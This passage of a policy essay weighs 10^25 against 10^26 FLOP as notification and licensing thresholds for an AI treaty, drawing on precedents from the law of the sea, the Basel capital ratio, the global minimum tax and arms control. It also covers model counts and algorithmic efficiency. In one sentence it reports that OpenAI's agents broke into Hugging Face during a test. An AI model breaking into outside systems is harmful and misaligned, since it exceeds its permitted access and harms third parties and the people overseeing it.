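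F also has to believe that the notices are complete, and small runs are easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites and other methods can usually find a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips if nobody is deliberately hiding it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. On Jack Clark's assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 H100s would take about 145 days to perform 10^25 operations and almost four years to perform 10^26. A small hidden data centre could therefore avoid the notice required at 10^25, but it would take too long to reach 10^26 for avoiding the licence to be practical. This favours putting the heavier duty at the higher number, though Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state works hard to conceal them.

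Several disputes would remain, most obviously over what a notice must contain. This could be anything from a developer's name and a compute estimate to the full code and data that MIRI wants. Another dispute is over what officials may do when a notice alarms them. If they can stop the run, 10^25 FLOP is effectively a licensing threshold, and L has given up what it was trying to protect.

The states would also have to agree on how to count. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and then adds 20% in post-training, for a total of 1.02 × 10^26. The developer never needs a licence if only pre-training counts, but if everything counts, it needs one when the model is nearly finished. The existing drafts also disagree on what an operation is. Miotti and Wasil count operations on 32-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues use the higher of two counts: the total converted to 16-bit operations,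 or the number of operations in whatever format the developer used. Aguirre adds the compute used to prepare the data and, for a model trained on a larger model's outputs, the compute used to train the larger model.

Finally, the treaty would need a way to change its thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold for the ban. In MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Because either country could block a lasting change, the initial threshold matters more than it would if regular revision were assured.

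Revising the thresholds could also undo the compromise between the two tiers. If the states lowered the licensing threshold to match MIRI's estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, but left the notification threshold alone, the licensing threshold would fall from 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. Almost every run that required a notice would then also require a licence, and L would again be arguing about a threshold it had refused at the start.

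## Past agreements whose numbers came from national rules

Unlike the researchers and campaigners who drafted AI treaties, diplomats have had to persuade foreign governments to sign agreements on numbers that were already in national law or policy, including the width of the territorial sea, the capital that banks must hold and the tax that multinational companies must pay. Each case raises the same four questions: where the final number came from, who gained from it, what persuaded states with no figure of their own, and whether the number lasted.

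### Where three, twelve and 200 miles came from

The territorial sea is the strip of water along a coast where a state can enforce its own laws. States argued for centuries about its width. The traditional limit was three nautical miles, supposedly because a state ruled only the water that a cannon on its shore could reach. A United Nations history (1998) repeats this explanation and notes that some scholars put the range of an eighteenth-century cannon at about three miles.

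Arthur Dean, who led the American delegation to a 1960 conference on the question, disputed this in *The Second Geneva Conference on the Law of the Sea* (1960). Apparently no cannon of the time could fire three miles, and the normal range was about a mile and a half until the middle of the nineteenth century. The United States was the first country known to have adopted three miles, when it declared a neutral zone of that width in 1793 during a European war. Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, picked the smallest distance he believed any nation claimed, because it could "admit of no opposition".

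The other figures have equally odd histories. The table gives an early use of each and the number of states that claimed it in 1973, when the UN's third conference on the law of the sea began. The early uses come mostly from Dean's account, and the counts come from the United Nations history.

| Width in nautical miles | An early use | States claiming it in 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | American neutrality zone, 1793 | 25 |
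| 4 to 10 | Spain's six miles, which Spain dated to the 1700s | 15 |
| 12 | Russian customs inspections, 1909 | 66 |
| 200 | Fishing and whaling zones off Chile and Peru, 1947 | 8 |

Dean was arguing against a 12-mile territorial sea, so he had a motive to point out that the Russian law covered only customs. But the United States had its own 12-mile customs zone from 1790 and never treated it as territory.

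Peru justified 200 miles as the farthest that a cold current rich in fish reaches from its coast, although at other times the current extends less than 100 miles. World Fishing's *The 200-mile limit's origins* traces the number instead to a map in a magazine article about the Panama Declaration of 1939. Both accounts could be true if the number came from the map and Peru used the current to justify it. In 1952 Chile, Ecuador and Peru jointly declared full sovereignty over at least 200 miles of sea, a much broader claim than one over fishing and whaling (United Nations, 1952).

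The limits of 3, 12 and 200 miles all began with narrower purposes than control of the sea, and governments later used them to claim that control. In the same way, a licensing treaty could adopt 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP even though both numbers now trigger lighter duties than licensing.

### The compromise that failed in 1960

Countries with large navies and long-distance fishing fleets wanted narrow territorial seas so that their ships could go almost anywhere, while countries without them generally wanted wide ones. At the first UN conference on the subject, in 1958, the United States arrived determined to keep the limit at three miles, according to Time's *The Three-Mile Limit*.

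Brown and Zartman explain in their chapter of Schuessler and van der Rijt's book that the United States cared most about oil and fish in 1945, when President Truman claimed the resources of the whole continental shelf, and most about submarines in 1958. It wanted its submarines to patrol freely near other countries' coasts, and was alarmed that Latin American states were citing Truman's claim as a precedent for their own claims.

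The 1958 conference couldn't agree on a width for the territorial sea. Iceland then claimed a 12-mile fishing zone, and four Middle Eastern states claimed 12-mile territorial seas. The United Nations record of the second conference, in 1960, shows a delegate remarking that nobody was proposing a return to three miles. The naval powers preferred three miles, but they lost that limit within two years because other states claimed wider ones without waiting for a treaty.

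Canada and the United States then offered a compromise, published by the United Nations as *Canada and United States of America* (1960). It would allow a state to claim a territorial sea of up to six miles and exclusive fishing rights out to 12. Foreign boats that had fished in the outer six miles for the five years before 1958 could continue for another ten years.

The six-mile compromise was well designed by the standards of bargaining theory. Six miles is the geometric midpoint between 3 and 12, and several countries already used it. States that wanted 12 miles got that limit for fishing but not for sovereignty. A two-tier AI treaty would divide the rival figures, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, in a similar way.

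The proposal won 54 votes to 28, with five abstentions. It needed two thirds of the votes cast for or against, and got 65.9%. *Many a Slip* (Sellars, 2020) describes how Dean had offered several Latin American states private deals in which the United States would give up its historic fishing rights off their coasts. He expected Chile to vote in favour and Ecuador to abstain, but in the final hours both governments told their delegates to vote against. If either had done what Dean expected, the proposal would have passed. With Ecuador abstaining, for example, the count would have been 54 out of 81, exactly two thirds.

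The sponsors also lost the vote of Japan, which had a huge fishing fleet and abstained because of an amendment meant to win over coastal states. Its abstention shows how a concession to one group can lose the support of another. Japan's vote alone wouldn't have been enough, since 55 out of 83 is 66.3%, just short of two-thirds.

Western delegates blamed India more than any other country. India objected less to the width of coastal waters than to letting foreign warships enter its waters without permission. The Western states offered to give notice instead. President Eisenhower and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada wrote personally to Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, but he refused to give way. India's refusal suggests that states could agree or nearly agree on a compute threshold and still have no treaty because they disagree over whether large training runs should require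 notice or a licence.

### Twelve miles in exchange for free passage

When the third conference began, states that claimed 12 miles outnumbered those that claimed three by more than two to one. The naval powers' main remaining objection concerned straits. The Strait of Hormuz, for instance, is 21 miles wide, so three-mile claims from both shores leave a 15-mile channel of open sea, while 12-mile claims leave none. The United Nations history estimates that a 12-mile limit would have put more than 100 such straits under national control.

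The Soviet Union, which had long claimed a 12-mile territorial sea, joined the United States in demanding free passage. Both countries had large navies, and that mattered more to their position than the number in Soviet law.

The coastal states would allow only "innocent passage", which required submarines to surface and gave aircraft no right to fly over. Negotiators eventually invented "transit passage", which let foreign ships and aircraft cross a strait without stopping, provided they followed safety and pollution rules and didn't threaten the coastal state. In return, the naval powers accepted a 12-mile territorial sea.

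The Latin American figure of 200 miles also survived, but with weaker rights. The 1982 convention gives each coastal state control of the fish, oil and minerals within that distance of its shore, while other countries' ships can still sail there. Chile gained a great deal from this, although it had originally claimed sovereignty over the whole zone. Its territorial sea has been 12 miles wide since 1986, according to *Chile* (2023), a summary of its maritime claims.

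The 200-mile zones disadvantaged landlocked states, which had no coastline to measure from, by giving coastal states control of about 87% of the known and estimated oil and gas under the sea. The convention gave landlocked states a right of access to the sea, but they had to accept or reject the convention as a whole, so they couldn't take that right and refuse the zones.

The Western powers had pushed for this all-or-nothing approach. Sellars argues that the 1960 defeat weakened their confidence in voting, so they persuaded the third conference to work by consensus and produce a single package. An American delegate quoted by i-law, a legal information service, complained that some countries had the votes and others had the power. AI talks could have the same problem, because a few states have nearly all the developers anywhere near 10^25 FLOP and most states have none.

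The 12- and 200-mile limits have lasted. The United States never ratified the convention, but it has claimed a 200-mile economic zone since 1983 and a 12-mile territorial sea since 1988.

### The 8% capital ratio

Banks lend mostly other people's money. Their capital, which is roughly the part that belongs to their owners, takes the first losses when borrowers don't repay. After Mexico and other countries struggled to repay their debts in 1982, the US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones, could then undercut them. Congress therefore passed a law in 1983 directing US officials to seek stronger capital standards abroad as well.

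The officials took the matter to the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the leading industrial economies, but made slow progress. In January 1987 American regulators and the Bank of England announced that they had agreed on a common method. Other members then faced the possibility that their banks might need to meet the Anglo-American standard to operate in New York and London. Japan reached an agreement with the two countries later that year, and the whole committee adopted an accord in July 1988.

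The accord required capital of at least 8% of a bank's assets, after weighting each asset for risk:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

Suppose a bank had $100 million each in company loans, home mortgages and American government bonds. The accord counted the company loans in full, the mortgages at half their value and the bonds at zero. The bank's risk-weighted assets were therefore $150 million, and it needed $12 million of capital.

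The committee didn't simply copy the 8% from a national rule. The existing American minimum was 6% of all assets, unweighted, so the bank in this example would have needed $18 million. (The two rules also defined capital differently.) The Bank of England set a separate ratio for each bank. The accord mainly adopted the two countries' method, and its text doesn't derive the 8% from any calculation. The accord's higher percentage produced a lower requirement for this bank because the rules counted different things, which shows why a state shouldn't judge a compute threshold by its size alone.

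American and British banks gained because their competitors now faced a similar rule. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors have argued that this was the purpose of the accord, and that American politicians used it to shift costs onto Japanese banks. In return, Japan's government won an important concession that let its banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shares as capital. Those shares had risen enormously in value, so Japanese banks could easily reach 8% in 1988, but doing so became much harder after the Tokyo stock market crashed in 1990.

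More than 100 countries eventually adopted the ratio, though most had no seat on the committee. They received no formal concession in return, but their banks wanted to borrow and do business abroad, where lenders and supervisors treated the ratio as a sign of soundness.

The Basel Committee has kept the basic minimum capital requirement at 8% while changing how it is calculated and what counts towards it. It rewrote the risk weights in 2004. In 2010, after the financial crisis, it more than doubled the share of capital that must be ordinary equity and added a further buffer on top. Governments could similarly keep 10^26 in the text of an agreement while changing which operations count towards it.

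### The 15% minimum tax

In 2021 most of the world's governments agreed that large multinational companies should pay tax of at least 15% in every country where they make a profit. If a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 9%, it owes another €6 million, ignoring some deductions. The low-tax country can collect this. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can.

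The 15% minimum tax rate did not come from any country's existing law. Ireland taxed company profits at 12.5%, a rate that had attracted many American firms. The OECD, which hosted the talks, had used the same rate in its 2020 estimates of what a minimum tax would raise. In spring 2021 the Biden administration proposed 21%, the rate it wanted to charge American companies on their foreign profits. By May it was asking for "at least 15%", and the G7 endorsed that wording in June.

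Ireland, Hungary and Estonia refused to sign in July. Ireland's government objected strongly to the words "at least" before 15%, which it thought would invite later increases. The October text dropped those words, and all three countries joined. The final rate was closer to Ireland's 12.5% than to the 21% the United States had first proposed. Ireland also kept its 12.5% rate for smaller companies, and Hungary won a longer transition.

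Most countries in the talks had no minimum rate to defend. Many poorer ones wanted a rate above 15%, and an association of African tax authorities had asked for at least 20%. The poorer countries got a separate rule that helps them tax payments such as interest and royalties when the receiving country taxes them at less than 9%. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka still refused to join in October. Staying out offered the others little protection, since another government could collect the tax on their companies anyway.

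The agreement also contains a number that more closely resembles the AI figures. The agreement covers only companies with yearly revenue of €750 million or more, a threshold that governments had agreed on in 2015 for a duty to report profits country by country. They had chosen it because it exempted 85% to 90% of multinational groups but still covered about 90% of corporate revenue. Six years later they reused it to decide who owes a new tax. Among these agreements, this is the clearest case of negotiators attaching a much heavier duty to a threshold from a reporting rule. The reuse made sense because companies above the threshold were already filing the necessary data. Developers who train models above 10^25 FLOP already keep records for the EU, which would give that figure a similar advantage in AI talks.

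The tax deal has held up less well than the 8% ratio. The US Congress never adopted the agreed rules. President Trump declared in January 2025 that the deal had no force in the United States, and Republicans in Congress drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. In June 2025 the other G7 members agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the rules that let foreign governments tax profits made outside their own borders, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. The wider group of countries accepted the arrangement in January 2026. American companies still owe top-up taxes that countries charge on profits made within their own borders.

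So the 15% figure still stands, but the country that had pushed for a higher one has won an exemption from much of the system. Under a compute treaty, a powerful state that came to regret a threshold of 10^25 FLOP might likewise find it easier to demand an exemption for its own developers than to renegotiate the number.

### Arms control and the principle behind the number

Weapons treaties contain many round numbers, so they are a natural place to look for Schelling's focal points. Troitskiy (2019), in *Focal Points in Arms Control*, found that focal points had played a limited part. States mostly argued about principles, and once they agreed on a principle, they usually settled the numbers fairly easily.

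His best example is the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The Soviet Union and its allies had more weapons than NATO. Moscow wanted both sides to cut by the same proportion, while NATO wanted both to end up with the same number. If one side has 30,000 tanks and the other has 20,000, cutting both by half leaves them with 15,000 and 10,000. Limiting both to 10,000 makes the stronger side scrap twice as many tanks as the weaker one. Each principle sounds fair but favours the side that proposed it. The deadlock ended in 1988, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted equal levels because he thought the Soviet forces in Eastern Europe were excessive and too expensive.

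By contrast, the limit of 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads in the 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia caused little trouble, according to senior negotiators. Arms control negotiators often find it harder to agree on inspections than on totals.

Troitskiy also describes a case in which a conspicuous number didn't lead to an agreement. Officials in both countries had come to regard 1,000 warheads as the lowest level a nuclear superpower could accept. Some argued that a superpower shouldn't have fewer warheads than all the smaller nuclear powers combined, and others that it needed ten times as many as any one of them. Both arguments led to about 1,000. In 2013 President Obama suggested cutting the American limit by up to a third, which would have brought it to about 1,030. Russia wouldn't endorse the goal, citing American plans for missile defence. The two sides still disagreed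 about what made a nuclear balance safe.

Troitskiy concludes that treaties resting on an agreed principle also tend to be more stable, but the evidence for this is thinner. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) notes that American and Russian observers say the 1991 START treaty rested on a shared idea of "strategic stability", and the treaty's preamble uses the phrase. But the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles rested on a simpler principle, that neither side would have any, and it collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

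The exact number may matter more in an AI agreement than it did in nuclear arms control. The superpowers had far more warheads than they needed, so neither lost much by accepting a limit of 1,550 instead of 1,600. But lowering a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP could require many more companies to get a licence, so states that agreed on a principle would still have a lot to argue about.

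Negotiators would probably still have to agree on the principle first, because the EU and the US aimed their figures at different generations of models. A negotiator who defends either figure without saying which models a licence should cover is in a similar position to the officials who agreed on 1,000 warheads for different reasons.

### Market access and the speed of change

Basel and the minimum tax deal spread partly because outsiders were worse off if they ignored them. A bank with too little capital risked losing access to New York and London, and if a government didn't collect the minimum tax, another government could collect it instead. The EU has similar leverage over AI companies that want European customers, and the United States has some over those that need American chips. If both adopted the same threshold, they could put pressure on developers elsewhere, as American and British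 bank regulators did in 1987. This pressure would work poorly against a military laboratory that already has its chips and sells nothing abroad.

Coastal states had a different kind of leverage because they could enforce their own figures at sea. Sellars records that Peru impounded American tuna boats within 200 miles of its coast, and that South Korea arrested Japanese trawlers. Negotiators had to deal with these claims because they were already being enforced. A government can't seize a training run in another country's data centre, so its compute threshold puts much less pressure on foreigners who don't need access to its market.

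The larger difference is that a compute figure loses its meaning much faster, by about a factor of three each year according to the estimate MIRI cites. A nautical mile is still 1,852 metres, and better guns, ships and drilling equipment took well over a century to make the three-mile limit obsolete. Bank supervisors had 16 years before they first rewrote their accord as a whole.

At that rate, even a quick negotiation would change the level of capability the number represents. The Basel Committee reached a final accord about 18 months after the Anglo-American announcement. Over the same period, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 1.9 × 10^25, most of the way to the EU's figure. The third conference on the law of the sea took nine years. If the trend somehow continued for that long, the same capability would need only 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100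 chips could perform in about half a week. The convention then took another 12 years to come into force.

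## How many models each figure catches, and how that changes

As developers spend more on training, more models exceed a fixed threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, which is a reason to raise it. But there is also a reason to lower it, because developers' methods improve and the models that stay below the threshold become more capable.

### Counting models from outside

In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models, listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The table sorts them by developer.

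| Developer | Country | Models above 10^25 | Estimates above 10^26 | Models with no numerical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Google | US | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Anthropic | US | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | US | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | US | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Inflection | US | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Nvidia | US | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhipu | China | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 0 | 0 |
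| Mistral | France | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 0 | 0 |

American companies account for 26 of the 33 models and Chinese companies for four. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's wider database, also shows the two countries accounting for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models. Only xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, was clearly above the American threshold. Epoch estimated 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, but called this speculative and thought the real number could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

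When a developer publishes a model's size and amount of training data, or the chips and time used to train it, Epoch can calculate the compute directly. Otherwise it often estimates compute from test scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute it knows, then finds the amount of compute that matches the new model's scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the EU's 10^25 threshold. For video models Epoch relied on even rougher evidence, such as whether users preferred a model's videos to those of a Meta model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP.

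Epoch rated only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, and none of those came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which together had 19 models on the list. Epoch also named 22 other models that it thought were probably below 10^25 FLOP but couldn't rule out. A licensing body could demand the actual compute figures from developers, but negotiators choosing the threshold would have to rely on estimates like these for other countries' models.

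### Why a later count is lower

CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, for a total of about 18 above 10^25. But in April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) had also used Epoch's data and put the number of models above 10^25 at about 30, including two above 10^26.

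The number of models ever trained above a threshold can't fall, so the two totals must cover different sets of models. CSIS describes Epoch's estimates as covering notable models "currently on the market", which would exclude any that developers have withdrawn. The CSIS count may also omit models without a numerical estimate. CSIS names only the three largest models, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between the totals comes from each kind of omission.

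The sources also disagree about individual models. CSIS puts GPT-4.5 above 10^26 FLOP, while Epoch's 2025 list had it at 6.4 × 10^25. If Epoch's estimate were too low by a factor of 2.2, which is the usual size of error, the model would be above 10^26.

All three models that CSIS counted above 10^26 FLOP came out in 2025, and none is from Google or Anthropic. The true number by May 2026 was probably higher, because outsiders had too little information to estimate the training compute of the newest models. The drop from 30 to 18 certainly doesn't mean that fewer companies were training large models.

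### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many released models would exceed each figure by the end of 2028. They expected the total compute devoted to AI worldwide to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute between large and small models in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of it went into models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest.

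The median forecast was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% range 45 to 148). If the medians are right, about half the models above the EU's figure will also be above the American one, compared with two out of 30 in April 2025. The lower threshold would then require about twice as many licences as the higher one, instead of fifteen times as many.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. By 2030, its median projection was 235.

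The three models that CSIS reports in May 2026 are far fewer than even the conservative scenario, with only seven months of 2026 left. To reach Kumar and Manning's median of 81, the count would have to grow about 3.5-fold every year. The missing models explain some of the shortfall, but both forecasts may also have been wrong to assume that developers would keep training larger models as they acquired more compute.

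Anthropic certainly acquired more compute. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A 10^26 FLOP training run costs roughly $100 million to $200 million, or 1% to 2% of that quarter's spending, so Anthropic could have afforded dozens of them.

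### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its Claude models. Most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Some took considerably less. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, gives his reasoning at length.

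McCandlish argued that compute is a poorer guide to progress than people expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He expects AI to do more of the research on algorithms, so capabilities could improve faster even if training runs hardly grow. He still thinks compute is essential to AI research, but he wants regulators to look also at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. A threshold of 10^26 on its own, he said, could miss capable models. He added that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. (In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test.)

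The total includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread about the disclosure. A shift in Anthropic's compute from pre-training to later stages therefore wouldn't explain the figure.

Four days earlier, David Sacks had put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, more than ten times McCandlish's upper limit for most Claude models. Both statements can be true, because McCandlish said "most", which leaves room for a few much larger models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models were above 10^26, with Fable 5.0 at perhaps 3 × 10^26. Sacks may also have been thinking of Anthropic's competitors, which McCandlish believes train less efficiently than Anthropic, although he can't see their data.

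Even so, the disclosure weakens Sacks's argument that 10^25 is a hundred times below the frontier, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish expects the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic favours to affect his own company more than most others, since it would cover more Claude models.

The disclosure weakens the case for 10^26, which American legislators have used to single out the most advanced developers, more than the case for 10^25. Under a treaty that required licences above 10^26, Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models without one. Informed outsiders wouldn't have known this. Before the disclosure, Nesov guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but he now thinks that several of them took less than 10^26.

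### How better methods shrink a threshold

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains it with a curve of capability against training compute. A better method, such as a new way of filtering data, shifts the curve so that developers reach each level of capability with less compute. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain, and multiplying it by the compute actually used gives what researchers call effective compute:

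effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If methods have become three times as efficient, a run of 10^26 FLOP achieves what 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have achieved with the old methods.

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Over the three years after Executive Order 14110 set its threshold in October 2023, the compute needed to match a 10^26 model would fall by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27:

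10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

So by October 2026 a developer could build the kind of model the order was meant to catch with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's figure of 10^25. At Jack Clark's 2024 prices, the run would cost about $4 million instead of $104 million. The amount needed would have dropped below the EU's figure around the end of 2025.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates of the rate of progress. Epoch found that required compute halved about every eight months, Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of around threefold a year, and Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025.

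*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggests slower progress. Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared the models' scores on fairly easy tests. Over the whole period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient, which is slightly less than a doubling each year.

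| Basis of the rate | Gain per year | Compute needed in October 2026 to match 10^26 in October 2023 | Time for the amount needed to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9-fold | 1.5 × 10^25 | 44 months |
| Epoch AI, halving every 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 | 27 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 1.6 × 10^24 | 20 months |

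The gains are probably larger at the scale a treaty would cover than in these small models. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per run, a millionth of the EU's threshold, and some methods help large runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with an invented design that improves efficiency by only 10% at 10^20 FLOP but fourfold at 10^25. Because gains can vary with scale, one yearly rate can't be exactly right for every size of model.

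### A sudden change in 2026

Those rates all cover the period up to 2025, and there are signs that progress has sped up since. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, and the models were tested after pre-training but before later refinement. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

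The trend combines better methods with larger training runs, which also lower perplexity, so it doesn't mean that algorithmic efficiency is improving seven times as fast. The slow period before 2026 is also a poor baseline. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering.

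A forum post in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and caught up by applying two years of research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Broader measures of capability don't show the same break in trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that its capability index has risen steadily, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have proposed that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could explain why the trend in perplexity changed and the trends in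 the indices didn't.

The new data are therefore good evidence that pre-training at OpenAI has improved quickly, but they don't establish a new rate to use in place of threefold. Nesov guesses that the new methods of 2026 were worth about three times as much compute, which is close to the old rate. A faster rate wouldn't change the worked example much yet. If the rate had been threefold until February 2026 and then jumped to tenfold, the 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 1.5 × 10^24, roughly what a steady fourfold rate gives. The faster rate would matter much more from now on, because a threshold would lose a factor of ten every year instead of every two years.

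### What a total can leave out

Epoch counts models that developers have announced. A licensing treaty would apply to training runs, including runs that fail and runs for models that are never released. The number of applications would therefore be higher than the number of announced models, perhaps by a lot.

Counting fine-tuned models separately could raise these totals. Epoch counts each large training run once, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by refining V3, as a single model. Kumar and Manning point out that legal duties might also fall on companies that modify somebody else's model. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and ten others each use another 6 × 10^24 to modify it, bringing the total for each modified model to 1.01 × 10^26. If a treaty requires a licence at 10^26 and counts the original training, all ten companies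 need one, but if it counts only the compute each company used itself, none of them does.

The same question comes up when a developer continues pre-training one of its own older models. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both do this instead of always starting from scratch. A developer could pass 10^26 FLOP in several steps over a year without planning a run of that size.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, can hide even more compute. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. If a model with 400 billion parameters generated 2 trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, that adds 1.6 × 10^24. The total of 7.6 × 10^24 is below both thresholds. But if the larger model took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the treaty counts that too, as Anthony Aguirre's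 proposal would, the small model is above both.

A training threshold also doesn't count the compute a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models do better when they think for longer, and companies can run many copies of a model as a team of agents. Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two countries with identical models could get very different results if one had far more chips.

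### How long an unchanged number can last

An outdated threshold can stay in a reporting law without doing obvious harm. The parties to a licensing treaty would care more about which models the threshold covered, and some might want to raise it while others wanted to lower it.

Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose states sign a treaty with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and over the next two years this growth continues and efficiency improves threefold a year. A state that accepted the threshold because it covered only the largest models would then want to raise it to 2.5 × 10^27. If another state had accepted it because of what a model trained with that much compute could do, it would want to lower it to about 1.1 × 10^25. Each could fairly say it was only restoring the threshold's original meaning, but their proposals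 would differ by a factor of 225.

Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that updates automatically to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. If Sacks is right that the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold today would be 10^26. This rule would keep the number of licences manageable, but each new largest run would raise the threshold for every developer, so increasingly capable models would be exempt each year. Applying the rule also requires knowing how much compute the largest run used, which developers usually keep secret.

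A treaty could instead keep 10^26 and apply it to effective compute. If it assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year from October 2023, each operation in October 2026 would count as 27, and the limit on actual operations would be 3.7 × 10^24. The parties would then argue about the rate, since assuming a fourfold yearly gain would make the limit less than half as high after three years. A common rate would also favour the most efficient developers, whose operations achieve more than the treaty assumes.

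Some people at the leading companies would prefer a unit other than FLOP. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Perplexity reflects better methods as well as more compute, but Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz adds that scores from different companies aren't easy to compare. For now, these problems make perplexity harder to write into a treaty than a number of operations.

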